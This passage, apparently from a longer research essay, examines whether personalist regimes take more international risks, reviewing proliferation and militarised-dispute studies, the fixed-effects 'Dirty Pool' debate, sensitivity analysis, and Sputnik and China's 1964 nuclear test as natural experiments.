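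In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, Bell (2016) reassessed the variables that earlier studies had used to explain which countries sought nuclear weapons. He found that most of them offered no strong explanation, and that even fewer improved predictions. He concluded that the quantitative findings were more tentative than scholars usually understood.

In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, Solingen welcomes Bell's article and agrees that the findings are tentative, but argues that most experts already knew this and that many qualitative studies also have serious limitations. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) aimed at prediction from the start, using statistical learning to compare how well different theories predicted cases not used to fit the model.

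Testing a model on new cases matters because one with many variables can fit 17 nuclear program starts by accident. For example, a researcher might find that island states with falling exports never sought a bomb, but only because there were few such states. Fitting the model to some countries and then using it to predict which others sought a bomb would expose the mistake.

Regime type may still affect risk even if it predicts poorly. Programmes started in fewer than one country-year in 400. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.2% for most governments and 0.5% for personalist ones, which is close to the ratio Way and Weeks estimated. Over 20 years, about 4% of the first group and 10% of the second would start a programme. Personalist rule would more than double the risk, yet an analyst who predicted a programme in every personalist regime would be wrong nine times out of ten. Bell's result is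 a reason to doubt the exact estimates and to avoid forecasting from a single trait, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that personalist rule raises the average risk.

### What a count of borders leaves out

A count of borders is an imperfect measure of threat. It would rank Brazil, which borders nearly every other country in South America, as more threatened than South Korea, whose only land neighbour is North Korea. The count also leaves out distant enemies, such as the United States in the case of Libya, and doesn't include protection from allies. Some of the personalist effect could therefore come from error in this measure.

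Comparing each country with itself does not solve this problem. It leaves out countries that never sought a bomb, because their outcome never changes, which cuts the sample from several thousand country-years to 771 with one set of dates and 657 with the other. It also fails to control for changes in threat, because borders hardly ever move. If a great power withdrew its protection while a ruler was tightening his grip, as happened in South Korea, the country's response would be counted as an effect of personalist rule.

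Muammar Gaddafi overthrew Libya's monarchy in September 1969, and Singh and Way's updated list has Libya seeking a bomb from 1970. British and American forces also left their bases in Libya in 1970, at Gaddafi's insistence. Because the new regime caused their departure, the effect of that departure is part of the regime's total effect, but it should be excluded from a comparison of regimes under equal pressure. Libya can't fully explain the estimate, which is even larger with the dates that leave Libya out.

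When Way and Weeks replaced borders with more direct measures of danger (one of three lists of rivalries, or involvement in militarised disputes), the personalist effect grew slightly. This counts against the idea that threat explains the whole gap. But rulers can create rivalries and disputes, so these estimates could be too high or too low. The draft also gives the same coefficient and standard error for two of the measures on one set of dates, which may be a copying error.

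A better measure would look at each country's situation in detail. In the appendix to *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) coded the level of threat each potential proliferator faced, its power relative to its adversaries, and the protection it had from allies. A measure like this would identify South Korea as exposed in 1970. But they applied it to the period before a country got a bomb or gave up trying, and a full comparison also needs threatened countries that never considered one.

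### Military regimes and hostile neighbours

Research on military dictatorships shows how much controlling for threat can change a result. Several studies, including Weeks's, had found that military regimes used force more readily than civilian ones. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, suspected that hostile neighbours caused both the military regimes and the fighting. A country that fears losing territory builds a large army, which can then take over the government.

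Kim first examined where juntas emerge and found them two to three times as likely in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals, depending on which list of rivalries he used. Rivalries over other issues had no clear effect. Territorial rivalry had no systematic relationship with other kinds of dictatorship, including personalist ones. This last result makes territorial threat a less likely confounder in Way and Weeks's study. The danger that a distant great power might remove a ruler could still be a confounder, because Kim measured threats to territory instead.

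Kim then asked which regimes started militarised disputes between 1946 and 2000. His main data contain about 850,000 observations, each recording whether one state started a dispute with a particular other state in a given year. The table below converts his basic estimates into odds relative to democracies, which are set at 1.

| Regime | No measure of threat | Territorial rivalries included | All rivalries included |
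|---|---|---|---|
| Juntas | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Civilian party regimes ("machines") | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Military personalist rulers ("strongmen") | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Civilian personalist rulers ("bosses") | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

In a model without a measure of threat, juntas have 46% higher odds of starting a dispute than party regimes, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). When the model includes territorial rivalries, the odds are 26% higher and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.19). Territorial rivalry therefore accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap, so Kim's conclusion that the association disappears is too strong.

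The gap closes when the model includes all rivalries. But one of Kim's lists defines a rivalry as at least three militarised disputes over the same issues, so the control partly contains the behaviour he wants to explain. Kim also treats territorial rivalries as given, though he acknowledges that military rulers may start them to strengthen their position at home. If they do, the control removes part of the effect of military rule.

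Other parts of Kim's analysis support his argument better. When he allowed each pair of states its own baseline, juntas were no more likely than party regimes to start disputes, even without a measure of threat in the model. Juntas did not start more disputes in the country-year data either. They started more territorial disputes than party regimes, but not more disputes over other issues. If officers were simply readier to use force, they should have started more of both.

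Civilian personalist rulers, by contrast, have odds of starting a dispute that are about two and a half times those of democracies, whether or not the model includes threat. The result is less clear for military personalist rulers, because most of their excess over democracies disappears when the model includes all rivalries. Kim's findings therefore support a regime effect for some personalist rulers, at least in their use of force, and suggest that threats explain much of juntas' apparent belligerence.

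### Whether threat shrinks the gap

An average difference between regimes does not test the override claim. Way and Weeks reported no model with an interaction between threat and regime type, so their results do not show whether the personalist gap shrinks or persists in dangerous situations.

Their form of regression can even mislead, because it assumes that personalist rule multiplies the odds of seeking a bomb by the same amount at every level of threat. Suppose the odds ratio is 5. If other governments have a 1% chance of seeking a bomb in calm conditions, personalist governments have a 4.8% chance. If danger raises the chance for other governments to 10%, the chance for personalist governments rises to about 36%. The gap grows from about 4 percentage points to 26 only because the model assumes a constant odds ratio, so this growth is not evidence against the override claim.

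The nuclear record contains too few starts to estimate the interaction between threat and regime well. In the most favourable case, the 17 starts would be spread as evenly as possible among personalist and other governments under high and low threat. Even then, the personalist ratio would have to differ between high and low threat by a factor of nearly seven for the difference to be statistically significant. A ratio of 4 under low threat and 2 under high threat would be important for policy, but the study would almost certainly fail to detect the difference.

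Researchers could gain some precision by including countries that explored building nuclear weapons without starting a full programme. Way and Weeks did this with Singh and Way's broader coding, which adds cases such as Switzerland, and the personalist effect remained. But a government that pays for a feasibility study has taken much less risk than one that builds a reprocessing plant, so using the larger sample changes the question somewhat.

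One of Kim's results comes closer to testing the override claim, although it concerns disputes rather than weapons. Civilian personalist rulers stood out as belligerent, and democracies and monarchies as peaceful, only in disputes that were not about territory. The override claim predicts this pattern if states feel more pressure when their land is at stake. But the subject of a dispute is a poor measure of pressure, because a ruler who claims a neighbour's province may have chosen the dispute himself.

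## Comparing pairs of states

A count of a country's borders or quarrels gives a rough idea of the danger it faces, but it doesn't show which state started a dispute. To find that out, researchers study pairs of states, called dyads, year by year. India and Pakistan in 1965 make up one dyad-year. For each dyad-year, they record whether the two states had a militarised dispute, meaning that one government threatened, displayed or used force against the other. In directed-dyad data, each pair appears twice a year, once for India starting a dispute with Pakistan and once for Pakistan starting one with India. A world of 150 states has 11,175 pairs and 22,350 directed pairs every year.

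Directed pairs suit the question of regime type because both members share a rivalry. Let α stand for everything the two have in common, such as a disputed border and a history of war, and let γ be the effect of personalist rule. Regime is 1 for a personalist government and 0 for a constrained one, as before:

chance that A starts a dispute with B = α + γ(regime of A)

chance that B starts a dispute with A = α + γ(regime of B).

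Subtracting one line from the other removes α. Suppose a personalist ruler governs A and starts eight disputes in 40 years, while B, a democracy, starts two. The gap of six can't come from the disputed border, because B has the same border.

The two states in a pair do not face the same threat, however. India, for example, is much larger than Pakistan. A weaker state may start disputes because it fears its position will get worse, or avoid them because it expects to lose. Researchers therefore control for relative power, or look for pairs in which one state changed its regime. In Pakistan, a civilian replaced the military ruler in December 1971, but the country also lost the war over Bangladesh that month, and with it more than half its population. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the new regime from the effect of Pakistan's greater weakness.

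Many dyadic studies ignore direction and test only whether two democracies have fewer disputes with each other. But if the regime account is right, a leader whom institutions can remove should be more careful with any rival, including a dictator, and testing this requires directed pairs.

### Which dictators start disputes

Weeks used directed pairs in her 2012 study to test whether elites restrain some dictators. She compared democracies with machines and juntas, whose elites can restrain the leader, and with the two personalist types, bosses (civilians) and strongmen (soldiers). For each directed pair in each year, she recorded whether the first state started a militarised dispute with the second. She controlled for familiar sources of conflict, such as the two states' military power, alliances and distance apart.

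Machines were no more likely than democracies to start disputes, while juntas, bosses and strongmen were more likely to. The largest difference was for bosses, whose odds of starting a dispute Kim later estimated at about two and a half times those of democracies. If a democracy had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting a dispute with each of 20 states within its reach, it would start at least one in about 2% of years. A boss in the same position would do so in about 5%.

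The comparison between machines and bosses is the most useful part of the study for the regime account. Both are civilian dictatorships without free elections, so elections can't explain why bosses start more disputes. A more plausible explanation is whether insiders can remove the leader. Selection could also produce the gap. Weeks's theory includes both mechanisms, but her results do not show how much each contributes.

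Threat could also explain part of the pattern, though Kim's results suggest that it does so far more for juntas than for bosses.

Militarised disputes are an uneven measure of risk-taking because they range from full-scale war to a navy's seizure of another country's trawlers, which carries little chance of serious harm. Comparing pairs of states also leaves out some of the gravest risks. A government that skips the safety tests on a warhead endangers its own soldiers and all its neighbours, so the choice can't be assigned to any one pair.

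### The "Dirty Pool" dispute

Researchers who pool thousands of pairs of states assume what statisticians call exchangeability. By King's (2001) account in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, this means roughly that once a researcher has accounted for power, distance, trade and the other measured variables, knowing the names of the two states should not help predict whether they will fight. The assumption is hard to believe, because someone who knew all of those variables would still expect more trouble between Iran and Iraq than between the United States and Mexico.

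Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim (a different scholar from the Kim who studied juntas) and David Yoon challenged the assumption in *Dirty Pool* (2001). When they used fixed effects to give each pair of states its own baseline, the association between democracy and peace disappeared. The journal *International Organization* printed their article with two critical replies, and King's task was to sort out the disagreement.

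King converted the competing results into relative risks. In this case, the relative risk is the number by which the chance of a dispute is multiplied when a pair's democracy score falls from 5 to −5. Because disputes are rare, it is close to

e^(−10β),

where β is the slope for one more point of democracy in a logistic regression. A slope of −0.059, for example, gives a relative risk of 1.8. The last three rows of the table come from unpublished work by King and Langche Zeng, who split Green, Kim and Yoon's data by period.

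| Analysis | Years | Pairs pooled | Each pair with its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Kim and Yoon | 1951–92 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Oneal and Russett | 1885–1992 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| King and Zeng | 1951–65 | | 0.9 |
| King and Zeng | 1965–85 | | 0.8 |
| King and Zeng | 1985–92 | | 6.0 |

A relative risk of 1.0 means democracy makes no difference. Allowing for the influence of earlier years changes most of these figures only slightly. The main exception is Oneal and Russett's fixed-effects estimate, which rises from 1.4 to 1.7.

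The figures differ so much mainly because most pairs of states never fight. Of the 3,075 pairs that Green, Kim and Yoon studied, 2,877 had no dispute between 1951 and 1992. If the model gives each pair its own baseline, it can fit 42 years of peace perfectly by setting that baseline extremely low. Nothing else about the pair, including whether its members were democracies, then affects the estimate.

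The version of the method that both teams used makes the loss of information easier to see. It takes the number of disputes in each pair as given and asks in which years they fell. For a pair with one dispute in T years, the chance that it fell in year t is

e^(βx_t) / (e^(βx_1) + … + e^(βx_T)),

where x_t is the pair's democracy score that year. A pair without disputes has no years to explain. A pair whose democracy score never changed also contributes nothing, because every year then has the same chance, 1/T, whatever the value of β.

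Even the pairs that remain contain little information. Suppose a pair spent two years with a score of −5 and two with a score of 5, and had one dispute. If the true relative risk is 1.8, the chance that the dispute fell in a particular undemocratic year is 1.8 / 5.6, or 32%. If democracy makes no difference, the chance is 25%. A researcher would need a great many such pairs to distinguish these two possibilities. Green, Kim and Yoon had 198 pairs with at least one dispute, and 116 of those had only one.

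#### The case for separate baselines

Green, Kim and Yoon's argument rests on causes that nobody has measured. The usual variables can't fully account for the hostility between India and Pakistan. If hostile pairs are also less democratic, some of the violence that researchers attribute to dictatorship comes from the hostility. King works out the direction of the error:

bias = (link between democracy and hostility) × (effect of hostility on disputes).

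Democracies probably face less international pressure, and pressure probably increases disputes, so pooling pairs of states biases the estimated effect of democracy downward. Because democracy is expected to reduce disputes, this bias makes it look more peaceful than it is. We would expect this confounding if the systemic account is correct.

Green, Kim and Yoon also argued that researchers would learn nothing about democracy from discovering new democratic pairs that had never fought, because they would not know how likely war between those states had been to begin with.

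#### The case against

Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, called the conclusion that democracy has no effect "simply nonsense". They illustrate the problem with a gene that raises the risk of cancer. Over five years, 10% of people without the gene develop cancer, compared with 50% of people with it. Giving each person a separate baseline would in effect discard everyone who stayed healthy. Only cancer patients, with and without the gene, would remain, so the difference between 10% and 50% would no longer be visible.

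Beck and Katz add that, by Green, Kim and Yoon's reasoning, any difference between units could be due to some peculiarity of each unit, so nobody could learn from comparing different units without an experiment.

Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Clear and Clean*, objected that democracy, trade and disputes had varied too little between 1951 and 1992 for a fixed-effects analysis. They extended the data back to the 1880s, and some of the effect returned. In the longer series, the 2,751 pairs that never had a dispute supplied 97,150 yearly observations, or 84% of the total. Oneal and Russett thought that so many years of peace must provide some evidence about the causes of war.

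#### What the exchange settled

King concluded that Green, Kim and Yoon had found a serious problem but not an adequate solution. The pooled estimate is still biased, even if the critics are right that fixed effects can't remove the bias. Extending the data also has a drawback, because it requires treating pairs of states in the 1890s as comparable with pairs in the 1980s.

Separate baselines can also remove part of what a researcher wants to measure. The United States and Canada may be at peace partly because both have been democracies for so long. If so, their low baseline is partly a result of democracy, and controlling for it is the same mistake as controlling for a post-treatment variable.

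The estimate of 1.0 is therefore poor evidence that regime type has no effect, and the 1.8 is poor evidence of how large the effect is. The 1.4 from the longer series is more informative than the 1.0, since more countries changed regime in a century than in four decades. But King calculated no margins of error, so the differences between these estimates may be less meaningful than they look.

Other methods keep the peaceful pairs. In a frailty model, each pair's tendency to fight varies randomly around what the measured variables predict. In a split-population model, some pairs would never fight, while others eventually might. Beck and Katz recommend both. King warns that the standard versions of these models treat a pair's unmeasured hostility as unrelated to how democratic the pair is, which assumes away the problem that Green, Kim and Yoon raised. Statisticians can relax that assumption,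 but King thinks better measures of hostility would help more than any of these methods.

Whether pairs drop out also depends on the outcome variable. Beck and Katz lost no pairs when they studied trade, which changes from year to year in every pair. A continuous measure of risk-taking would have the same advantage, but democracy changes so slowly that a pair's baseline would still absorb much of its effect.

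### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A researcher can leave hidden causes in place and use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong one would have to be to produce the observed pattern by itself. An early example comes from the debate over smoking. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the nonsmokers' risk of lung cancer, so such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the difference by itself.

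The general calculation uses two numbers. D is how many times as common the hidden cause is in one group as in the other, and W is how many times it multiplies the risk. The largest ratio that the hidden cause can produce is

D × W / (D + W − 1).

Suppose that a history of hostility triples the risk of a dispute, and that every undemocratic pair has such a history but only a third of democratic pairs do. D and W are then both 3, and the ratio of the undemocratic pairs' risk to the democratic pairs' risk is 9 / 5, or 1.8. A hidden cause of that strength could produce a ratio as large as the one Green, Kim and Yoon found in their pooled data, even if democracy had no effect.

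In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) applied this method to the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. They report that overturning it would require a confounder 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs than in others. The confounder would also have to change the risk of war by a factor of at least 47. If the two factors were equal, each would have to be about 94. Imai and Lo call the finding at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

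The multiple applies to a cause of war, which would have to be 47 times rarer among democratic pairs. A cause of peace could be spread much more evenly between democratic and other pairs. Suppose an influence always prevents war and is present in all democratic pairs and half of the others. Democratic pairs would then never fight and other pairs sometimes would, even though the influence was only twice as common among democratic pairs. A shared protector might be such an influence.

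The closest Imai and Lo come to testing this is a variable that records whether either state had a defensive alliance with a great power. The prevalence of such alliances differed between democratic and other pairs by a factor of about 2 to 4, depending on how they measured democracy. But the alliances were associated with a difference of only about a third in the risk of a dispute, so by the formula they could produce a ratio of no more than about 1.2. This is crude evidence against one systemic explanation, because the variable does not record whether the two states had the same protector or whether either needed protection.

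The figure of 47 also concerns war. Under three of the study's four measures of democracy, no two democracies fought a war in the data, so the ratio is infinite. Only the fourth measure gives 47. A figure that depends so heavily on the definition of democracy must rest on very few wars. It would also be biased if scholars were reluctant to class a country as democratic after it had fought a democracy. This kind of sensitivity analysis deals only with hidden causes, not with errors in classification.

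The evidence is much weaker for militarised disputes of all kinds, which are closer to everyday risk-taking than war is. On the measure that gives 47 for war, disputes were only about 2.5 times as common in other pairs as in democratic ones. A hidden cause with D and W of about 4.5 could account for that difference, and long rivalries might well be strong enough. The pattern was reversed in Africa and the Middle East, where democratic pairs had about twice the risk of disputes that other pairs had, on the same measure.

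### Pairs that share a member

Apart from bias, dyadic data also make results look more precise than they are, because the pairs are not independent. King gives the example of a data set containing the pairs United States–Iraq, United States–Iran and Iraq–Iran. A new American president may change relations in two of these pairs at once, and a war between Iraq and Iran may change American policy towards both.

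Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. With 100 states there are 4,950 pairs, and each pair shares a member with 196 others. If the outcomes of any two pairs that share a member have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the average outcome is larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor of

1 + (196 × 0.05) = 10.8.

The 4,950 pairs then contain about as much information as 458 independent pairs, and a researcher who ignores the overlap will report a margin of error less than a third of the correct size.

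The most common correction is to cluster standard errors by pair. This allows the errors for India–Pakistan in 1965 and 1966 to be correlated, but still treats those for India–Pakistan and India–China as unrelated. Dyadic clustering also allows correlation between the errors of any two pairs that share a state. It works best with many states, and can produce misleading standard errors when one state, such as the United States, appears in a large share of the disputes.

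Researchers can also model the overlap directly by giving each state one tendency to start disputes and another to attract them. Another option is a permutation test, which shuffles the regime labels among the states, leaves the network of disputes unchanged, and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one. King suggested borrowing methods from studies of salamanders in which biologists paired every male with every female and recorded which pairs mated.

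Coalitions are a harder problem because when many states join a war against one enemy, a single decision by the coalition's leader can appear in the data as a dozen separate disputes. Researchers often count only the states that were involved from the start, but that does not help if those states had already coordinated their decisions. These corrections widen the margin of error but do not remove hidden causes, so the estimate may still be biased.

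### Pressure that falls on every state at once

Waltz's argument is about the whole international system, so comparing pairs of states within a year can't test it. Suppose that a struggle between two superpowers raises the chance of a dispute from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 for every pair of states. A researcher who gives each year its own baseline will attribute the whole increase to the year. The estimated effect of threat will then reflect only differences between pairs, such as whether India has more reason to fear Pakistan than Brazil has to fear Argentina. Whether that effect is weak or strong, it would neither count against Waltz's theory nor confirm it.

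A study with year baselines can still test whether the gap between regimes narrows in dangerous times. If the override claim is right, democracy should have made less difference in periods when the whole system was more dangerous.

King and Zeng's figures fit this pattern. Democracy has no visible benefit in the tense decades before 1985, but as the Cold War ends, undemocratic pairs become six times as likely as democratic pairs to have a dispute. However, these estimates come from fixed effects within short periods, when few of the pairs that had disputes can also have changed regime. King reports that the effect of democracy was much more stable, though not constant, when he pooled the pairs.

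Earlier work also counts against reading the figures as support for the override claim. Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, found that democracy, distance and a large imbalance of power each reduced disputes between 1885 and 1992. They report that democracy had this benefit during the Cold War, after it and for many decades before it. However, their study pools the pairs, so the hostility that worried Green, Kim and Yoon could have exaggerated the effect in every period.

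A longer series would not easily settle the matter, because it would still cover only about three distributions of power. The world had several great powers until 1945, two until 1991 and one for some time after that. Observing more pairs of states does not add to that number, and much else changed from one period to the next.

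## Using a rival's surprise breakthrough

More years of data add few new distributions of power, but a rival can look more dangerous within a single day if it unexpectedly tests an atomic bomb, launches a satellite or releases a far more capable AI system. Other governments usually have the same constitutions and legislatures a month after such an event as a month before, and mostly the same leaders. If one of them starts taking more risks in those weeks, a change of regime is unlikely to be the reason.

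A rival's breakthrough is a natural experiment only if its timing is unrelated to what the reacting country was about to do anyway. The American withdrawal from South Korea was a poor natural experiment because Park may have expected it and prepared. Governments usually have less warning of a rival's technical success, since the rival has good reason to hide its progress.

### The procedure

A researcher using this design would take six steps:

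1. Date the news by when people learned of it, which may differ for officials and the public.
2. Prove that it was a surprise, using forecasts written beforehand. Memoirs are a poor substitute, because officials like to claim that they saw it coming.
3. Choose the outcomes before looking at the data, such as the number of safety tests that weapons programmes skip in the next six months.
4. Find a comparison group that the news should not affect, such as states beyond the rival's reach or hazardous programmes in unrelated fields.
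5. Repeat the calculation for placebo dates, when no such news arrived.
6. List everything else that happened at about the same time and could have had the same effect.

Surprise is a matter of degree. Suppose the threat score is 10 if a rival has a new weapon and 4 if it doesn't. Someone who believes with probability p that the rival is about to succeed already perceives a threat of 10p + 4(1 − p). The news raises this to 10, so the jump is

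(1 − p)(10 − 4).

The jump is 1.2 points for officials who had put the probability at 80% and 5.4 points for members of the public who had put it at 10%.

If risk-taking rises in proportion to perceived threat and the officials skip one more safety test after the news, the breakthrough caused them to skip five in total. They skipped the other four earlier, as they grew more confident that the rival would succeed. Comparing the months before and after the news would leave out those four.

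### A placebo test

Suppose a government sends an average of 4 spy flights a month over hostile territory in the six months before the news and 9 a month in the six months after it, a rise of 5. The researcher repeats the calculation for 59 earlier months, each early enough that the six months after it end before the news arrived. If none of them shows as large a rise, the real month ranks first out of 60. If the news made no difference and was equally likely to arrive in any of the 60 months, the chance of ranking first would be 1 in 60, or 0.017. If the real month ranked third, the chance of ranking third or higher would be 3 in 60, or 0.05.

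This figure is valid only if the researcher chose the date and the outcome in advance. Someone who tried five unrelated outcomes would have about an 8% chance (1 − (59/60)^5) of finding at least one with its largest rise in the right month. Trying several dates, such as those of two launches a month apart, causes the same problem.

The placebo test can also mislead if the number of flights was already growing at an increasing rate. The latest month would then show a larger rise than the earlier placebo months even without any news. A comparison group helps because a similar acceleration in its figures would reveal the trend. The placebo test also can't separate the effects of two events in the same month.

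### What officials and the public knew about Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch's timing was fairly independent of American weapons policy, because both countries had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. But the announcements also gave everyone some warning.

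American officials had much more warning. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017) reports that CIA analysts estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. The analysts did not know the date, and in July 1957 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to assign a probability to any launch date.

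The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in showing that it gave good warning. But Ryan and Keeley quote a 1958 internal review in which the CIA conceded that its analysts had estimated what the Soviets could do but had not predicted that they would do it. For officials, then, Sputnik was a smaller surprise than the first Soviet atomic test of 1949, which came earlier than they expected.

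The satellite's weight did surprise officials. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, recounts that President Eisenhower told reporters his scientists were astonished that it weighed 184 pounds. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the National Security Council that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed. The relevant news for officials was therefore the power of the rocket, which could also carry a warhead.

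Members of Congress and journalists learned much more from the launch because they had known less beforehand. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* describes newspapers that took the satellite as proof of a Soviet missile able to reach American cities. On 21 October, the magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years, and its editor was furious that the public had not known.

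It is less clear how alarmed ordinary Americans were. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whom the Eisenhower chapter cites, argues that most of them did not panic and that politicians and the news media created the crisis. A researcher should therefore use opinion polls to measure the public's reaction separately from that of Congress and the press.

### Eisenhower's restraint

Five days after the launch, Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He had better information than his critics because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and their pictures showed that Soviet long-range missiles were still in early testing. Dulles advised him to tell the public about the flights, but he refused because that would have put them at risk. In December his science adviser, James Killian, reported that the country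 was probably behind in missiles because it had started later, not because its technology was inferior.

Eisenhower's critics wanted far more spending. Senator Stuart Symington blamed the president's budget cuts for a Soviet lead in missiles, and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings in November. Both men were leading candidates for the next Democratic presidential nomination. Eisenhower's approval rating had fallen from 79% in January to 57% in November. The defence budget then rose by about $2 billion, although Eisenhower did not believe the country's security required it.

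Pressure from abroad worked partly through democratic politics. The Sputnik launch barely changed Eisenhower's own view of the danger, but it changed what voters, legislators and newspapers demanded of him. A dictator with the same reconnaissance photographs and no opposition could have ignored the satellite. Elections and a free press pushed a cautious president to do more, although in explanations based on regime type they usually restrain leaders.

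Democracy also limited his response. In November Eisenhower told the National Security Council that a group "sitting in the Kremlin" would probably adopt an expensive set of defence proposals in full, whatever the effect on its people. This is a direct claim about regime type from the person making the decision, but he was guessing about the Kremlin and had already decided the proposals cost too much. His restraint may also have had more to do with the U-2 photographs than with democracy.

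### More spending or more risk

Most of the American response cost money but created little danger, so it does not count as risk-taking. The government created NASA as a civilian space agency, built radars to detect incoming missiles, and paid for science education.

Spy flights are a better measure. Eisenhower admitted that he would consider Soviet flights over the United States an act of war, so he knew what he was risking. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, writes that U-2 flights over Soviet missile fields became more urgent after Sputnik. In 1960 the Soviets shot one down, and a summit about Berlin collapsed. But the flights had begun before Sputnik, so only an increase in their number or danger would count as a response to it. A monthly record of flights would suit the placebo test.

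Lehman also describes how the Pentagon hurried the Polaris missile submarine into service. Engineers cut an attack submarine already under construction in two and inserted a section for missiles, which allowed the first patrol in 1960 instead of about 1965. Whether that was risk-taking depends on what the navy left out to save five years. It may have skipped safety tests or simply avoided designing a new hull, and a researcher could not tell which from the speed alone.

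### Rival causes in 1957

Several other events could explain what the United States did that winter. The Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile on 26 August, almost six weeks before Sputnik. A recession had begun, an influenza pandemic was spreading, and the president faced a crisis over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. The recession and Little Rock probably account for some of his fall in the polls, which made it harder for him to resist demands for spending. A placebo test using monthly data would not separate these causes from Sputnik.

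The Gaither report is the most important alternative explanation for the spending. Eisenhower appointed the Gaither committee in April 1957 to study shelters against nuclear attack, but its members went further. They proposed raising the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, among measures that would add $3–5 billion a year to defence spending. Eisenhower thought the Kremlin would adopt these proposals. The committee began work six months before Sputnik, so it would probably have asked for more money even without the launch. But its warnings reached the president in November and the newspapers in December, when Sputnik had already alarmed readers.

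It would therefore be wrong either to ignore the report or to subtract its whole effect. Part of the report's influence came from Sputnik, and removing that part would again mean controlling for a post-treatment variable. The records of 1957 do not show how the $2 billion divides between Sputnik and the report.

The administration's plan to improve mathematics and science teaching became part of the reaction to Sputnik, but Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary in charge of education, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided to shift the education programme in that direction before the launch. Sputnik added momentum to the plan. Researchers can catch such cases only by checking when officials first proposed a policy, as well as when the legislature passed it.

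The length of the window matters too. NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, but most of that money followed President Kennedy's promise in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon. By then the country had a new president and a Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth, so a study that attributed the whole Moon programme to Sputnik would also count the effects of those two events.

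### Why one shocked country is not enough

Even a perfect study of Sputnik could not reveal a regime effect. In the interaction model, the news moves Threat from 0 to 1 while Regime stays the same, so Risk rises by b in a constrained government and by b + d in a personalist one. The initial gap between regimes, c, is the same before and after the news, so it cancels out. The United States had a constrained government, so its response to Sputnik gives at best an estimate of b.

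If the same news reaches both kinds of government, subtracting one group's change from the other's gives d, as in the earlier comparison of personalist and constrained governments that lost a foreign garrison. The estimate is sound only if the news frightened both groups equally.

### The Chinese test of October 1964

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. Democracies and dictatorships across Asia and the Pacific learned of it on the same day, so the test seems like a good opportunity to compare them.

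The test was not a complete surprise, however. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) collects declassified documents showing what American officials expected. In August, the intelligence agencies concluded in the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) that a test would probably not occur until after the end of the year. On 11 September, the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that a test could happen at almost any time. On 29 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk warned publicly that an explosion might occur soon, and newspapers abroad printed reports such as NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon*.

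The news therefore has two dates, 29 September and 16 October. A researcher who used only the second would treat anything governments did in the 17 days between them as normal behaviour. The United States had announced the test in advance to weaken its effect on world opinion. As with Sputnik, the larger surprise for specialists was technical. They had expected a plutonium bomb, but the device contained enriched uranium from a source they could not identify.

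| State | Regime | Exposure to China | Alliance protection | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Elected government | Disputed land border; lost a war to China in 1962 | No defence treaty with a nuclear power | Publicly rejected a bomb, then approved work on an underground nuclear explosion |
| Japan | Elected government | Near, but separated by sea | Security treaty with the United States | Sought and received an American assurance |
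| Taiwan | One-party dictatorship under Chiang Kai-shek | Claimed by Beijing; about 100 miles from the mainland | Defence treaty with the United States | Wanted a preventive attack with American support |
| Australia | Elected government | Distant | Defence treaty with the United States and New Zealand | No comparable nuclear decision; introduced conscription in November, mainly over Indonesia and South-East Asia |

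#### India and Japan

India and Japan both had elected governments, so the contrast between them is better evidence about exposure and protection than about regime type. Eisaku Sato, who became Japan's prime minister in November 1964, went to Washington in January 1965. *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (The Japan Times, 2008) recounts that he sought a guarantee of nuclear protection and that President Johnson replied, "You have my assurance." Sato also told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that in a war with China he would expect immediate American nuclear retaliation. *Japan's Reaction to a Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation*, a 1962 memorandum from Roger Hilsman of the State Department, had forecast that a Chinese test would not alter Japan's basic approach to nuclear weapons. The memorandum predates the test by two years, so hindsight cannot have shaped the forecast.

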